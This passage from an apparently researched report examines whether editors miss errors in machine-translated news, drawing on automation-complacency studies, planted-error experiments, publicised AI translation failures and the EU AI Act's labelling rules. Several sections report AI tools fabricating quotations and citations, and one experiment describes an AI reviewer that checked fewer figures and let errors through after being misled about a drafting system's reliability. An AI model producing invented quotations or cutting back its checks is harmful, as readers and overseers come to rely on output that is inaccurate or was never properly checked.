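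Subject knowledge should help journalists more with some stories than others. A political reporter will know that a party "launches" a leadership race and may recognise a minister's misspelled name. But most news is new to the reader, and even an expert in criminal law could not be sure from the French alone who had refused bail.

The largest difference is that journalists may cut half the article and reorganise the rest, whereas professional post-editors learn to change only what they need to. Cutting removes errors that nobody noticed, which would raise the measured catch rate even if the checking was no better. Rewriting also gives journalists more chances to make new mistakes, as the NLP experts did. If they work from the translation alone, they can turn an odd sentence into a convincing false one, like the student's claim that Steve Jobs had invested in *Toy Story*.

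A newsroom could measure some of this itself by planting errors, as *QE4PE* did. Someone would add a few false numbers, names and attributions to ordinary drafts, record how many the editors corrected during a normal shift, and remove the rest before publication. Editors who knew about the test might check more carefully than usual, so the result would probably overstate how many errors they usually catch.

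## Whether reviewers grow complacent

A newsroom editor, unlike the reviewers in those experiments, may read good drafts for days, and a common worry is that the editor will check less and less carefully. Studies of other automated systems support that worry, but none of the research discussed here has shown this happening in translation. Professional translators who worked with pre-marked errors rejected most of the false marks, although a few accepted them at high rates. The experiments with marked errors could easily have missed complacency, because the marks were wrong so often that the translators had little reason to relax.

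### Four explanations for a missed error

Suppose a bilingual editor approves the French sentence in which Lich refuses bail. Complacency is one possible explanation, but there are at least three others, and each would lead editors to miss errors in different circumstances.

| Explanation | What happened | When misses should rise | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The editor did not open the English, because earlier drafts had been fine | After a long run of good drafts, especially when other work competes for attention | Seeing the machine fail |
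| Automation bias | The editor read the English but trusted the machine's version over it | When the editor believes a capable system wrote the draft | Hiding where the draft came from |
| Priming | The French wording shaped how the editor read the English | Whenever the editor reads a draft first, even one by a person | Reading the English before the French |
| Lack of time or language knowledge | The editor could not compare the texts properly | On deadline and in difficult passages, whoever wrote the draft | More time, or an editor who knows the language better |

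These explanations can combine. An editor short of time has to skip something, and will probably skip the comparison that has rarely revealed a problem.

### Research on other automated systems

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems and decision aids. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had shown this in a 1993 flight simulation in which participants steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they did well in both cases.

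Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This suggests that an instruction to check every word, like the one at The Canadian Press, will not be enough on its own. Adding a second editor may not be enough either.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention plays a central part in both. An editor can look at the English source text without taking it in. A newsroom that records only whether editors opened the source text would count that as a proper check.

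The people monitoring engines in the simulation had nothing to do with the automated task until something failed, whereas a post-editor changes the text all the time, if only to fit the house style. This activity may keep editors alert, or it may use up the attention they need to compare meanings.

The effort of making a correction also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels that they knew came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a machine-translated sentence likewise takes more work than approving it, because the editor has to rewrite it. The report adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a good first week with a new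 translation tool could have a lasting effect on how editors use it.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things when they are rare, even when no machine is helping them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

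Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. An editor affected this way would compare fewer sentences with the original and accept more doubtful ones. This would also happen with copy from a very good human translator, so the effect doesn't depend on trusting a machine.

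Later studies with images have repeatedly found the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in no more than 10 per cent of images. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

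The players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared, not just to how often they found anything. If editors do the same, correcting clumsy phrases all day will not keep them alert to a missing "not". Even if machine drafts still contain plenty of errors, the most damaging kinds could become too rare for editors to expect.

People can miss many rare targets even when they know how often the targets occur. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The researchers told the students what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10 per cent, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average.

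Taking a majority vote made this slightly worse. If three people each have a 48.9 per cent chance of recognising a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two of them do so is 48.4 per cent. Newsrooms do better because one editor who spots an error can correct it without a vote. Two editors with the same 48.9 per cent chance would together catch 74 per cent of errors if their misses were unrelated. But two editors who have come to expect clean drafts will tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure would be lower.

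Few remedies have worked. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs, but the only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary images with bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20 per cent of the cells people sorted were cancerous. People missed fewer of these when half of the practice images mixed in with the work showed cancerous cells than when 20 per cent did. A newsroom could copy this by regularly giving editors practice drafts with many planted errors and showing them the answers. Wolfe's method also produced more false alarms, so editors might change more sentences that were already correct.

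None of these studies tested reading or proofreading, so the size of the effect on a translation desk is unknown. It could be smaller, because an editor has to read the whole article and cannot stop early on the assumption that it has no errors. Some misses in visual search are also hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance, and an editor can return to a sentence until the story is published. The effect could also be larger, because a sentence whose meaning has been reversed can look like any other, which can make it harder to spot than a weapon in a bag.

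### Priming by the draft

Carl and Schaeffer write in *Why Translation Is Difficult* (2017) that post-editors are "heavily primed" by the machine's draft and accept wording they would not have produced themselves. Their evidence comes from comparing several people's translations of the same short English texts.

Researchers measured how much translators' choices varied. When 22 people translated "He was given four life sentences" into Spanish, all of them used *cuatro* for "four", but they handled "given" in 14 different ways. The entropy of their choices is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the proportion of translators who chose each option. The perplexity, 2 to the power of H, is roughly the number of equally popular options that would give the same entropy. It is 1 for "four" and about 12 for "given".

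Carl and Schaeffer then compared eight translations from scratch with eight post-edited ones, in German and Spanish. The post-edited versions were more literal and had lower perplexity for every class of word. Carl and Schaeffer cite an example from Čulo and colleagues (2014), in which the software translated "In a gesture" as *In einer Geste* and post-editors often kept it. People who translated from scratch chose more natural phrases such as *Als Geste*, which is about four times as common in German books.

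This result shows that the draft influences the final text, but it does not test priming directly. Eight people who start from the same draft will produce similar texts even if they check every word, because they have no reason to replace an acceptable phrase. The drafts also came from older statistical systems.

Priming explains the calques at The Canadian Press better than complacency does. The editor who wrote "concert of voices", for instance, had worked on the phrase but stayed close to the machine's metaphor. Priming explains omissions less convincingly, since the draft contains no wording to copy. An editor who misses an omission more likely did not compare the draft with the source, or compared them too quickly.

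### Where post-editors look

Eye-tracking cameras record where on a screen a person looks and for how long, so they could show whether editors stop consulting the source text. Researchers have mostly used them to study which passages are difficult. Carl and Schaeffer describe a 2012 experiment by Dragsted with eight translators, who looked longer and more often at words they translated in many different ways.

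A machine draft seems to draw attention away from the original. Poirier and Roy cite Martikainen and Kübler (2016), who report that translators' attention moves mainly from the source text to the translation when they work from a draft. They also cite a 2021 study by Volkart and colleagues that confirmed this emphasis. Post-editing partly requires this shift, because the draft is the text that needs correcting. Complacency would mean, more specifically, that editors look at the source text less after a run of good drafts than they did at the start.

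Existing recordings may not show whether reviewers grow complacent. The database that Carl and Schaeffer used holds more than 1,500 sessions of translation, post-editing and other writing, many with eye-movement data. But the source texts in their study were only 110 to 160 words long, so participants would have had little time to get used to a reliable system. Eye movements also show only where people looked, not what they understood.

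### Translators who check AI's error marks

The closest tests of over-reliance come from research on judging translations. For *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to review English–German translations in which GPT-4 had marked likely errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks before scoring each passage. The researchers compared their results with those of annotators who had to find every error themselves.

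To check whether annotators relied too much on the AI, the researchers damaged 12% of the passages and made sure the AI did not mark the damage. For instance, they made a sentence about a postponed meeting end with "squirrels are never". Each annotator saw both the damaged and the original version.

| Result | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted damage | 56% | 71% |
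| Damaged version had more marked errors than the original | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version got a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |

Annotators with AI help were therefore more likely to mark an obvious error that the AI had missed, the opposite of what we would expect if they had grown complacent. They did worse on the score comparison, perhaps because the AI's other marks had already lowered their opinion of the undamaged version. The 56 per cent in the first row probably understates how often annotators without help noticed the damage, since they usually gave the damaged version a lower score even when they had not marked the damage.

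Annotators did not become over-reliant on the AI as the work went on. They made about as many changes at the end as at the beginning. Seeing the AI fail made them more cautious. They accepted 84 per cent of its marks in the document before a damaged passage and 73 per cent in the document after it.

These results are reassuring about a tool that often makes visible mistakes, but less informative about one that rarely does. Roughly one passage in eight contained nonsense that the AI had ignored, so nobody saw hundreds of correct passages in a row. The planted errors were also far more obvious than a wrong name or a missing negation.

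Annotators usually added nothing where the AI had marked no errors. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI had found nearly all the errors, but complacent annotators would have behaved the same way.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the AI had found every error. In that study, professional translators marked 2.7 times as many errors in news translations as two automatic systems did, one of them also based on GPT-4. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators without help marked less than a third as many errors as the AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the instructions and the way annotators recorded errors differed. But annotators who mark few errors in general will also add few to what the AI has found, whether or not they trust it.

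Riley and colleagues tested deference by marking correct words as major errors. Reviewers left 12.8 per cent of these false marks unchanged for Chinese–English translations and 24.8 per cent for English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8 and 13.5 per cent, because a few reviewers accepted far more than the rest. One English–German reviewer kept 78.8 per cent. A newsroom that looked only at its average could overlook such a reviewer.

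The reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had made the marks, so their mistakes cannot have come from a special trust in AI. They may have deferred to any earlier judgement, or not bothered to delete a mark. Accepting a false mark also means seeing an error that isn't there, whereas editors worry about reviewers missing real errors.

In the same experiment, professional translators overlooked many errors even without AI suggestions to rely on. When they rechecked their own earlier work, they marked additional errors equal to 30 per cent of their original total for Chinese–English and 41 per cent for English–German.

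### Reviewing text from language models

Experiments on language-model output in other fields have also found low catch rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions about as often as wrong facts.

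In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and with 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Even when they recognised a problem, they often did not change their own ratings. They revised 21 per cent of their ratings where the AI was wrong, only slightly more than the 17 per cent they revised where it was right.

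About a quarter of the assessments in that comparison contained a planted error, so rarity cannot explain why the experts missed so many. The doctors' results do not show the cause either, and the low catch rates could reflect hurry, difficult material or ordinary inattention. To show that AI made the doctors less careful, the researchers would need to compare them with doctors who reviewed the same messages but believed a colleague had written them.

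### When checking less is reasonable

An editor who spends less time on drafts from a better system may be making a sensible decision. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out a simple model of this. Suppose a draft has a probability *q* of containing one serious error, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. Correcting it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes of later work. The best checking time is then

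V = κ ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*).

If the share of drafts with a serious error is below the threshold *q*†, checking takes more time than it is worth, and the editor should not check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85 per cent. The editor should spend 16 minutes on a draft if 20 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, and just over 4 minutes if 2 per cent do.

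Complacency here means checking less than the true error rate justifies. Four minutes per draft is enough if one draft in fifty contains a serious error but too little if one in five does, so an observer who does not know the rate cannot tell whether an editor is complacent. A single missed error does not prove complacency, because some errors get through even when an editor spends the right amount of time checking.

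The model fits accounting better than news. It measures all the harm from an error in minutes, and the person checking takes all of it into account. When a newspaper wrongly reports that someone refused bail, much of the harm falls on that person, so an editor who considers only the newsroom's trouble will stop checking too soon. The worker in the model also knows the error rate, whereas an editor who has found no mistakes for a month may have had good drafts or may have missed the mistakes in bad ones.

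The same ambiguity affects evidence from office work. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used an AI model for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They worked faster than consultants without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment where a mistake would have few consequences for them. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate on the task.

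Lijo tested the second idea on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A false belief about reliability was enough to cause the misses, though people may respond differently.

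### What a newsroom experiment would need

A newsroom experiment would need to vary how often the drafts contain errors while keeping the test errors the same. One group of editors could work through forty clean drafts and another through forty with frequent serious errors. Both would then receive the same test articles with the same planted errors. If the first group missed more of these errors and spent less time on the source text, that would be good evidence that reliable machine translation makes editors check less. Only the first few test articles would count, because finding an error would make the editors more careful again.

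The researchers would need further comparisons to separate the other explanations. They could test for automation bias by telling some editors that a colleague had translated the article, and for priming by showing some editors the source text before the draft. They would also have to vary the deadline and the amount of other work, and test how well each editor knew the source language. To distinguish complacency from reasonable checking, they could tell some editors the true error rate.

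If a newsroom planted an error in one of every fifty drafts during normal shifts, it would need 3,900 drafts to give reviewers the 78 chances to catch one that Sarti and colleagues had per condition. An edition that translates 30 articles a day would need 130 days to get through that many. A laboratory test would be quicker, but participants might stay alert because they were being watched.

None of the studies discussed here included such an experiment with journalists. Sarti and colleagues planted serious errors but did not vary how often errors occurred. Zouhar and colleagues varied the AI's help but not its reliability. A publisher may have run its own test and kept the results private.

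## Reported failures in publishing

Without a newsroom experiment, the remaining evidence of what reviewers miss comes from errors that became public. The AI translation failures that drew attention mostly involved output nobody had checked or publishers outside the news business. Two lists of AI mistakes, discussed below, include no correction to a news article that AI translated and a person then reviewed. The lists offer limited reassurance, because they can include only errors that someone noticed and made public.

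### Translation without review

In February 2025 the Japanese public broadcaster NHK shut down an AI subtitle service over the name of islands that Japan controls and China also claims, known as the Senkakus in Japan and the Diaoyus in China. The service created English subtitles from the audio of NHK's live international channel, and Google's software translated these into other languages in real time, according to a Jiji news agency report in the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

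On 10 February, an NHK employee noticed that Chinese subtitles on an item about China's reaction to a Japan–US summit read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". NHK ended the subtitle service the same day. Two days later, its president, Nobuo Inaba, called it "not an appropriate service for NHK" and said the broadcaster urgently needed its own AI translation system, according to a Japanese newspaper report in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

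The name had appeared before, and when NHK reviewed the previous week, it found similar mistakes from the preceding four days, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). The service had been running since 2020, so there may have been many more. NHK had warned viewers that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, but nobody could check the live subtitles before they went out.

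The subtitles used Diaoyu, the ordinary Chinese name for the islands, which breached NHK's policy on the contested name. NHK reacted strongly because the name touched on a territorial dispute. Dropping a "not" from a budget story would have distorted the meaning more, but it probably wouldn't have led to a press conference.

During the South Korean broadcaster KBS's YouTube broadcast of NASA's Artemis II launch in April 2026, AI software translated technical terms into Korean swear words in the live subtitles, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *KBS AI Subtitle Error Broadcasts Profanity During Artemis II Launch* (2026). KBS apologised and promised better filtering, which can block swear words but would not catch errors such as wrong numbers.

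An earlier case involved written articles. In August 2023 the American publisher G/O Media closed the small newsroom of Gizmodo en Español, which had written its own stories and adapted others from the English site. The publisher replaced this work with automatic translations, according to The Verge's *Gizmodo shuts down Spanish language site AI translations*. The site told readers under each new article that the translation was automatic and might differ slightly from the original. Some articles began in Spanish and switched to English partway through, according to Best of AI's *Gizmodo replaces staff of its Spanish language site with AI*, a summary of The Verge's report. Anyone who read such an article to the end would have noticed the switch, even without seeing the original.

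### Translation that people were supposed to check

The best-documented failure of reviewed AI translation is on Wikipedia. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models and requires them to review every sentence. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia restricted OKA's translators in early 2026 after volunteer editors found errors in their translations.

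One draft cited a page of a book on the origins of the French La Bourdonnaye family. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found that it did not mention the family. In an article on the French Senate election of 1879, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material. To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found errors there too. Some articles had sources swapped or unsourced sentences added.

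The AI may not have caused all of these failures. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, OKA founder Jonathan Zimmermann (writing as 7804j) says that in the most serious case, a translator added material not in the original, along with an irrelevant citation. Zimmermann thinks the AI draft made this bad decision easier to overlook. A bilingual review should have caught the addition, whoever made it, but the translators were reviewing their own work, and Zimmermann acknowledges that some had clearly not read it.

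In its job advertisement, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours' work a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length. At 40 hours a week, that is two to eight hours per article. In OKA's study of 119 translated articles, translation took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. Those articles may have been longer than usual, but a translator aiming for 20 a week would have had little time for checking. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas. Some of the problem cases came from translators with unusually high output for the hours they worked, which OKA now regards as a warning sign.

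Under the new limits, an OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for unsupported content will be blocked if another example is found. Other editors may then delete that person's translations unless an experienced editor takes responsibility for them. 404 Media does not say how long the individual errors had been online, but Data Phoenix's *AI translations are flooding Wikipedia articles with errors and hallucinations* traces the editors' discussion of OKA's work to October 2022.

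OKA has since told translators to give each finished draft to a second language model, which compares it with the source text and lists possible omissions, additions and inaccuracies. Zimmermann says early results are promising and that this check supplements human review. It should be good at finding added paragraphs, but it will not show whether a cited book supports a claim, because the model is given only the two articles.

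Editors could find these errors more easily because Wikipedia articles cite their sources, often to the page, and anyone can see who added a sentence and when. Readers of a translated news story usually have no such citations or edit history to check.

Springer Nature, an academic publisher, also promised human checks when it offered authors free machine translations of their books. In 2024 it used DeepL to translate *'Capital' in the East*, a book about Marx by a group of Indian academics, into German. The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026) reports that the chapter headings translated "capital" as *Hauptstadt* (a capital city) instead of *Kapital*. Springer Nature told the newspaper that professional editors review its AI translations, that such errors are rare, and that this one came from a limited pilot that had ended. The Guardian does not say who noticed the errors, how long they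 remained or whether the publisher corrected them.

A German reader could tell without seeing the English that something was wrong with a book on Marx whose chapters seem to be about a city. Short headings give translation software little context, which may explain the mistake, but they are also the first thing a reviewer sees. It seems more likely that the human check was very light, or did not happen, than that a careful editor missed the error.

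The Guardian also reports that German publishers typically pay two to eight euros a page for post-editing, about a quarter of the average rate for translating from scratch. Laura Radosh, a translator in Berlin, said that post-editing took just as long. The article does not connect these rates with Springer Nature's pilot, but such low rates give reviewers a strong incentive to hurry.

### Similar failures outside translation

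The clearest recent example of journalists reviewing AI text and missing an error involves rewriting rather than translation. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to turn its reporters' stories into new versions for different audiences. In April 2026, its Sacramento Bee published an AI version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who worked on the original story had reviewed the AI version, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review.

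The Bee removed the sentence shortly after publication but did not publish a correction, which apparently broke McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

Like the mistranslation about Lich, this error concerned who did what in a story about alleged crimes. The reporters knew the facts far better than most people who check a translation, and they still missed it. Their knowledge may even have made the error harder to notice, since someone who already knows which woman said what can read the right meaning into a confusing sentence. CJR suggests another reason, which is that checking AI versions adds to reporters' work.

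The New York Times made a different kind of mistake on 14 April, when it published a false quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, called politicians who had left the party "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper later said in a note that the reporter should have checked it.

A reader searched Poilievre's speeches from March, found nothing like the quotation, and questioned it on social media the day after publication. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later, according to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026). This method would not have worked on a translated quotation, because a translation's wording never matches the original and a failed search would not show that the quotation was false. The reader would have to find the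 speech in its original language and understand it.

Reports of published errors do not always make clear whether a reviewer missed the error or nobody checked. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a fact box in the Danish newspaper Politiken that gave wrong information about an author's books and prizes. Politiken said that its procedures always require human approval, but that staff had not carried out the check properly this time. A newsroom that skips reviews needs to enforce its rule, while one whose reviewers miss errors may need to give them more time or a different method.

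### Why corrections to translated news are rare

Tobitt's running list of AI failures in journalism had 33 entries by mid-October 2026, none about a translated news article. The media section of Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* has no translation case either. But such lists can miss even publicised translation failures. Tobitt's leaves out the NHK and Gizmodo en Español cases, and Indicator's leaves out the NHK case.

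Both lists favour errors that are easy to recognise. More than a third of Tobitt's entries concern invented authors or experts. In others, a publisher left a chatbot's remarks in the text, as The Telegraph apparently did in May 2026 with a suggestion for "two additional subheads". A reader can spot such remarks at once, unlike most accuracy errors.

The lack of corrections could mean that reviewed translations contain few serious errors, or that errors are common but nobody notices them. Most people read a translation because they cannot read the original, and those who can read both have little reason to compare them. The original reporter and the people quoted in the story could spot a mistake more easily, but they may never see the translation.

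Even when someone notices an error, the public may not hear about it. The Sacramento Bee, for example, changed a sentence on its website without adding a note. Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, realised in late 2025 that two of his blog posts contained quotations made up by AI, but he did not correct them at the time. The Dutch newspaper NRC exposed the problem in March 2026, after one of its journalists found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Clumsy wording seems even less likely to lead to a correction, since the agency errors stayed on Canadian news sites for months.

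A published correction may not mention translation. If it mentions only that an earlier version misstated a court's decision, a search for AI translation errors will not find it. English-language lists can also miss local cases, although Tobitt's list includes some from Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands.

Counts of reported errors can be far too low. In late 2022 the technology site CNET began a test in which editors expanded and corrected AI drafts of 77 short articles on personal finance. After someone publicly pointed out factual errors in one of them, CNET checked all 77 edited articles and corrected 41. Only a few needed substantial changes, and the AI software is now far out of date, so the figure is no guide to today's error rates.

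Zimmermann's defence of OKA has the same weakness. He writes that "well under 1%" of its 10,000 articles were ever flagged for problems like those in the Wikipedia dispute, but that figure counts only the problems people reported. Before its audit, CNET could have said that readers had found problems in one article out of 77, or 1.3 per cent. Lebleu found several errors in the first few translations he checked, which suggests that OKA's true error rate is higher than its complaint rate, though his sample was too small to show by how much.

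A newsroom also can't tell from complaints alone how many errors its reviewers miss. An edition that translates 30 articles a day publishes almost 11,000 a year. Suppose one in a hundred contains a serious error, and readers report one in twenty of those errors. The newsroom will hear about five or six a year. The number would be the same if only one article in a thousand had a serious error and readers reported half of them. To distinguish the two cases, the newsroom would need a bilingual review of a random sample of its published translations.

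## What readers are told, and how they respond

Most readers of a translated article cannot compare it with the original, so they rely on the publisher to tell them how it was produced. European Union law has required publishers to disclose AI-generated news since 2 August 2026, but it exempts text that a person has properly reviewed, and most of the newsrooms discussed so far promise some human check. Each newsroom's own policy therefore largely determines what readers are told. Experiments suggest that labels mentioning AI make people trust a story somewhat less, whether or not the story is accurate.

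### The EU's disclosure rule

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are meant to help regulators apply the Act consistently, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of it. They define public interest broadly enough to include politics, justice, health and any economic, scientific or cultural development open to public debate. That covers most of what a newspaper prints, including a report on whether a court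 granted someone bail. Text behind a paywall counts as published, so the rule also covers Le Monde's subscriber-only articles.

The news organisation is the deployer, even when freelancers do the work for it. A publisher outside the EU has to comply if it directs its output at readers inside the EU, so the rule almost certainly covers the BBC's Polish service. Outlets that only pass on someone else's AI-generated text are not deployers, so a newspaper that prints an agency's machine translation probably has no duty of its own. If the agency had to label the dispatch, the Commission would expect the agency to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, to make sure readers still see the label.

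The Commission gives the example of a company that hires an advertising agency and is not a deployer because it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, whether Le Figaro is a deployer for its English edition, which Worldcrunch produces, depends on which of the two decides how to use AI.

### How the rule treats translations

A related rule, Article 50(2), requires the makers of AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. But the Commission lists AI-generated translation, along with spellchecking and grammar correction, as a minor alteration that needs no such mark. Client editors therefore cannot count on a hidden mark to identify a machine-translated dispatch.

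Summaries need a mark despite the exemption for translations, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. An article that a language model translates and condenses in one step therefore probably needs a mark, even though the newsroom may consider it a translation.

The most natural reading of the guidelines is that a publisher must label an AI translation of a news story unless someone has reviewed it. Their examples of text exempt from the labelling duty include an article that a person wrote and AI helped to translate, provided that someone has reviewed the translation. That example would be unnecessary if the duty never covered translations. A court could still disagree with that reading. A publisher might argue that if translation is a minor alteration under one rule, it cannot be "manipulation" under the other, so no translation needs a label.

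Publishers need not label texts that they published before 2 August 2026, so they can leave old machine translations in their archives as they are. A translation made in July and published in September falls under the rule, because the rule goes by the date of publication.

Where a label is compulsory, readers must be able to notice it easily when they first see the text. The Commission gives the start of an article as an example of where to put it. A notice that appears only in the terms of use is not enough, and a line at the foot of the page would probably not be enough either.

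Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June. According to the Commission's questions and answers about the code, titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, it adds no duties beyond those in the Act. The main benefit of signing is that publishers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. This total includes makers of AI systems as well as organisations that use them, so it gives little indication of how many newsrooms have joined.

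The code comes with an optional EU icon in three variants. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, says tests with users in several countries found that clearly indicating whether AI had created or modified content made it easier for the public to understand. Readers who understand where a text came from may still not know how far to rely on it.

### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people with professional judgement and knowledge of its subject. They must at least check its facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority.

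Spellchecking, automated review and quick approval without real engagement do not qualify for the exemption, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applies. The exemption also ends if AI makes substantive changes after an editor signs off. A newsroom that has a person check a translation and then uses a language model to tighten it for the website would need to review the text again or label it.

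These definitions suit articles that AI wrote from scratch, where the main danger is an invented fact, but they suit translations less well. The guidelines require the reviewer to know the subject, but they don't mention knowing the source language or require anyone to compare the translation with the source text. Four kinds of check would probably perform as follows on the sentence that the machine translated into French as Lich refusing bail.

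| Check on the French translation | Probably enough for the exemption? | Likely to catch the bail error? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar only | No | No |
| A second AI system compares the texts, then a person corrects the grammar | No | Possibly, through the AI system |
| An editor reads only the French and checks some facts against other reports | Yes | Only if the bail decision is one of those facts |
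| A translator compares every sentence with the English and trusts the original reporter's facts | Probably | Yes |

The last row is less certain than it should be. A translator who compares the texts closely has done the work most likely to remove accuracy errors, but has not checked whether the original article was true. On a strict reading, this review lacks the minimum of fact-checking. The Commission presumably did not intend such a strict reading, given its own example of a reviewed translation. The original newsroom will also normally have checked the facts already.

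The third row is a bigger problem for readers. An editor could correctly confirm Lich's name, the date of the arrest and the date of the court's review, and the article could still wrongly say that Lich turned down bail. A regulator would have little reason to object, because the editor would have engaged with the substance.

### Two views of the exemption

One argument for the exemption from AI labelling is that a publisher that has examined a text and accepts responsibility for it has treated it like any other article. Readers can hold that publisher to account however the first draft was produced. The person or body responsible must be publicly identifiable, with contact details that are easy to find. A compulsory AI label could mislead readers into thinking that nobody had checked the article. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to keep paying people to review translations, because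 they would have to add the label if they stopped.

*Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the test as a high bar and says publishers will need documented workflows that name who is responsible. *EU AI Act update*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recommends reviewing contracts with journalists and distributors so that the duty to label stays with whoever makes the decisions.

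The argument against leaving reviewed translations unlabelled is that nobody outside the newsroom can see whether a review was careful. An editor who compares every sentence with the original and one who skims the translation can both publish without a label. The guidelines rule out skimming, but they set no minimum time, require no published record and give no test for telling a cursory approval from a fast but competent review. The research on complacency suggests that an editor may begin with careful reviews and drift towards skimming without any change in the official procedure.

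Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories classed as media service providers under EU law may rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards. This spares newsrooms extra paperwork, but a desk that usually reads only the translation may be able to claim the exemption without changing anything.

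Penalties could deter the worst cases. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A small publisher with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but a reader who doesn't know that AI translated an article has no reason to complain. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how regulators assess compliance.

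The second view is more persuasive for translation. The exemption rewards editorial responsibility, which is worth having, but that responsibility determines who answers for an error after someone has found it. It does little to ensure that anyone looks for errors. A regulator could partly address this by asking for a few saved drafts along with the published versions, which would at least show whether reviewers correct meaning as well as style.

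### What newsrooms write on their translations

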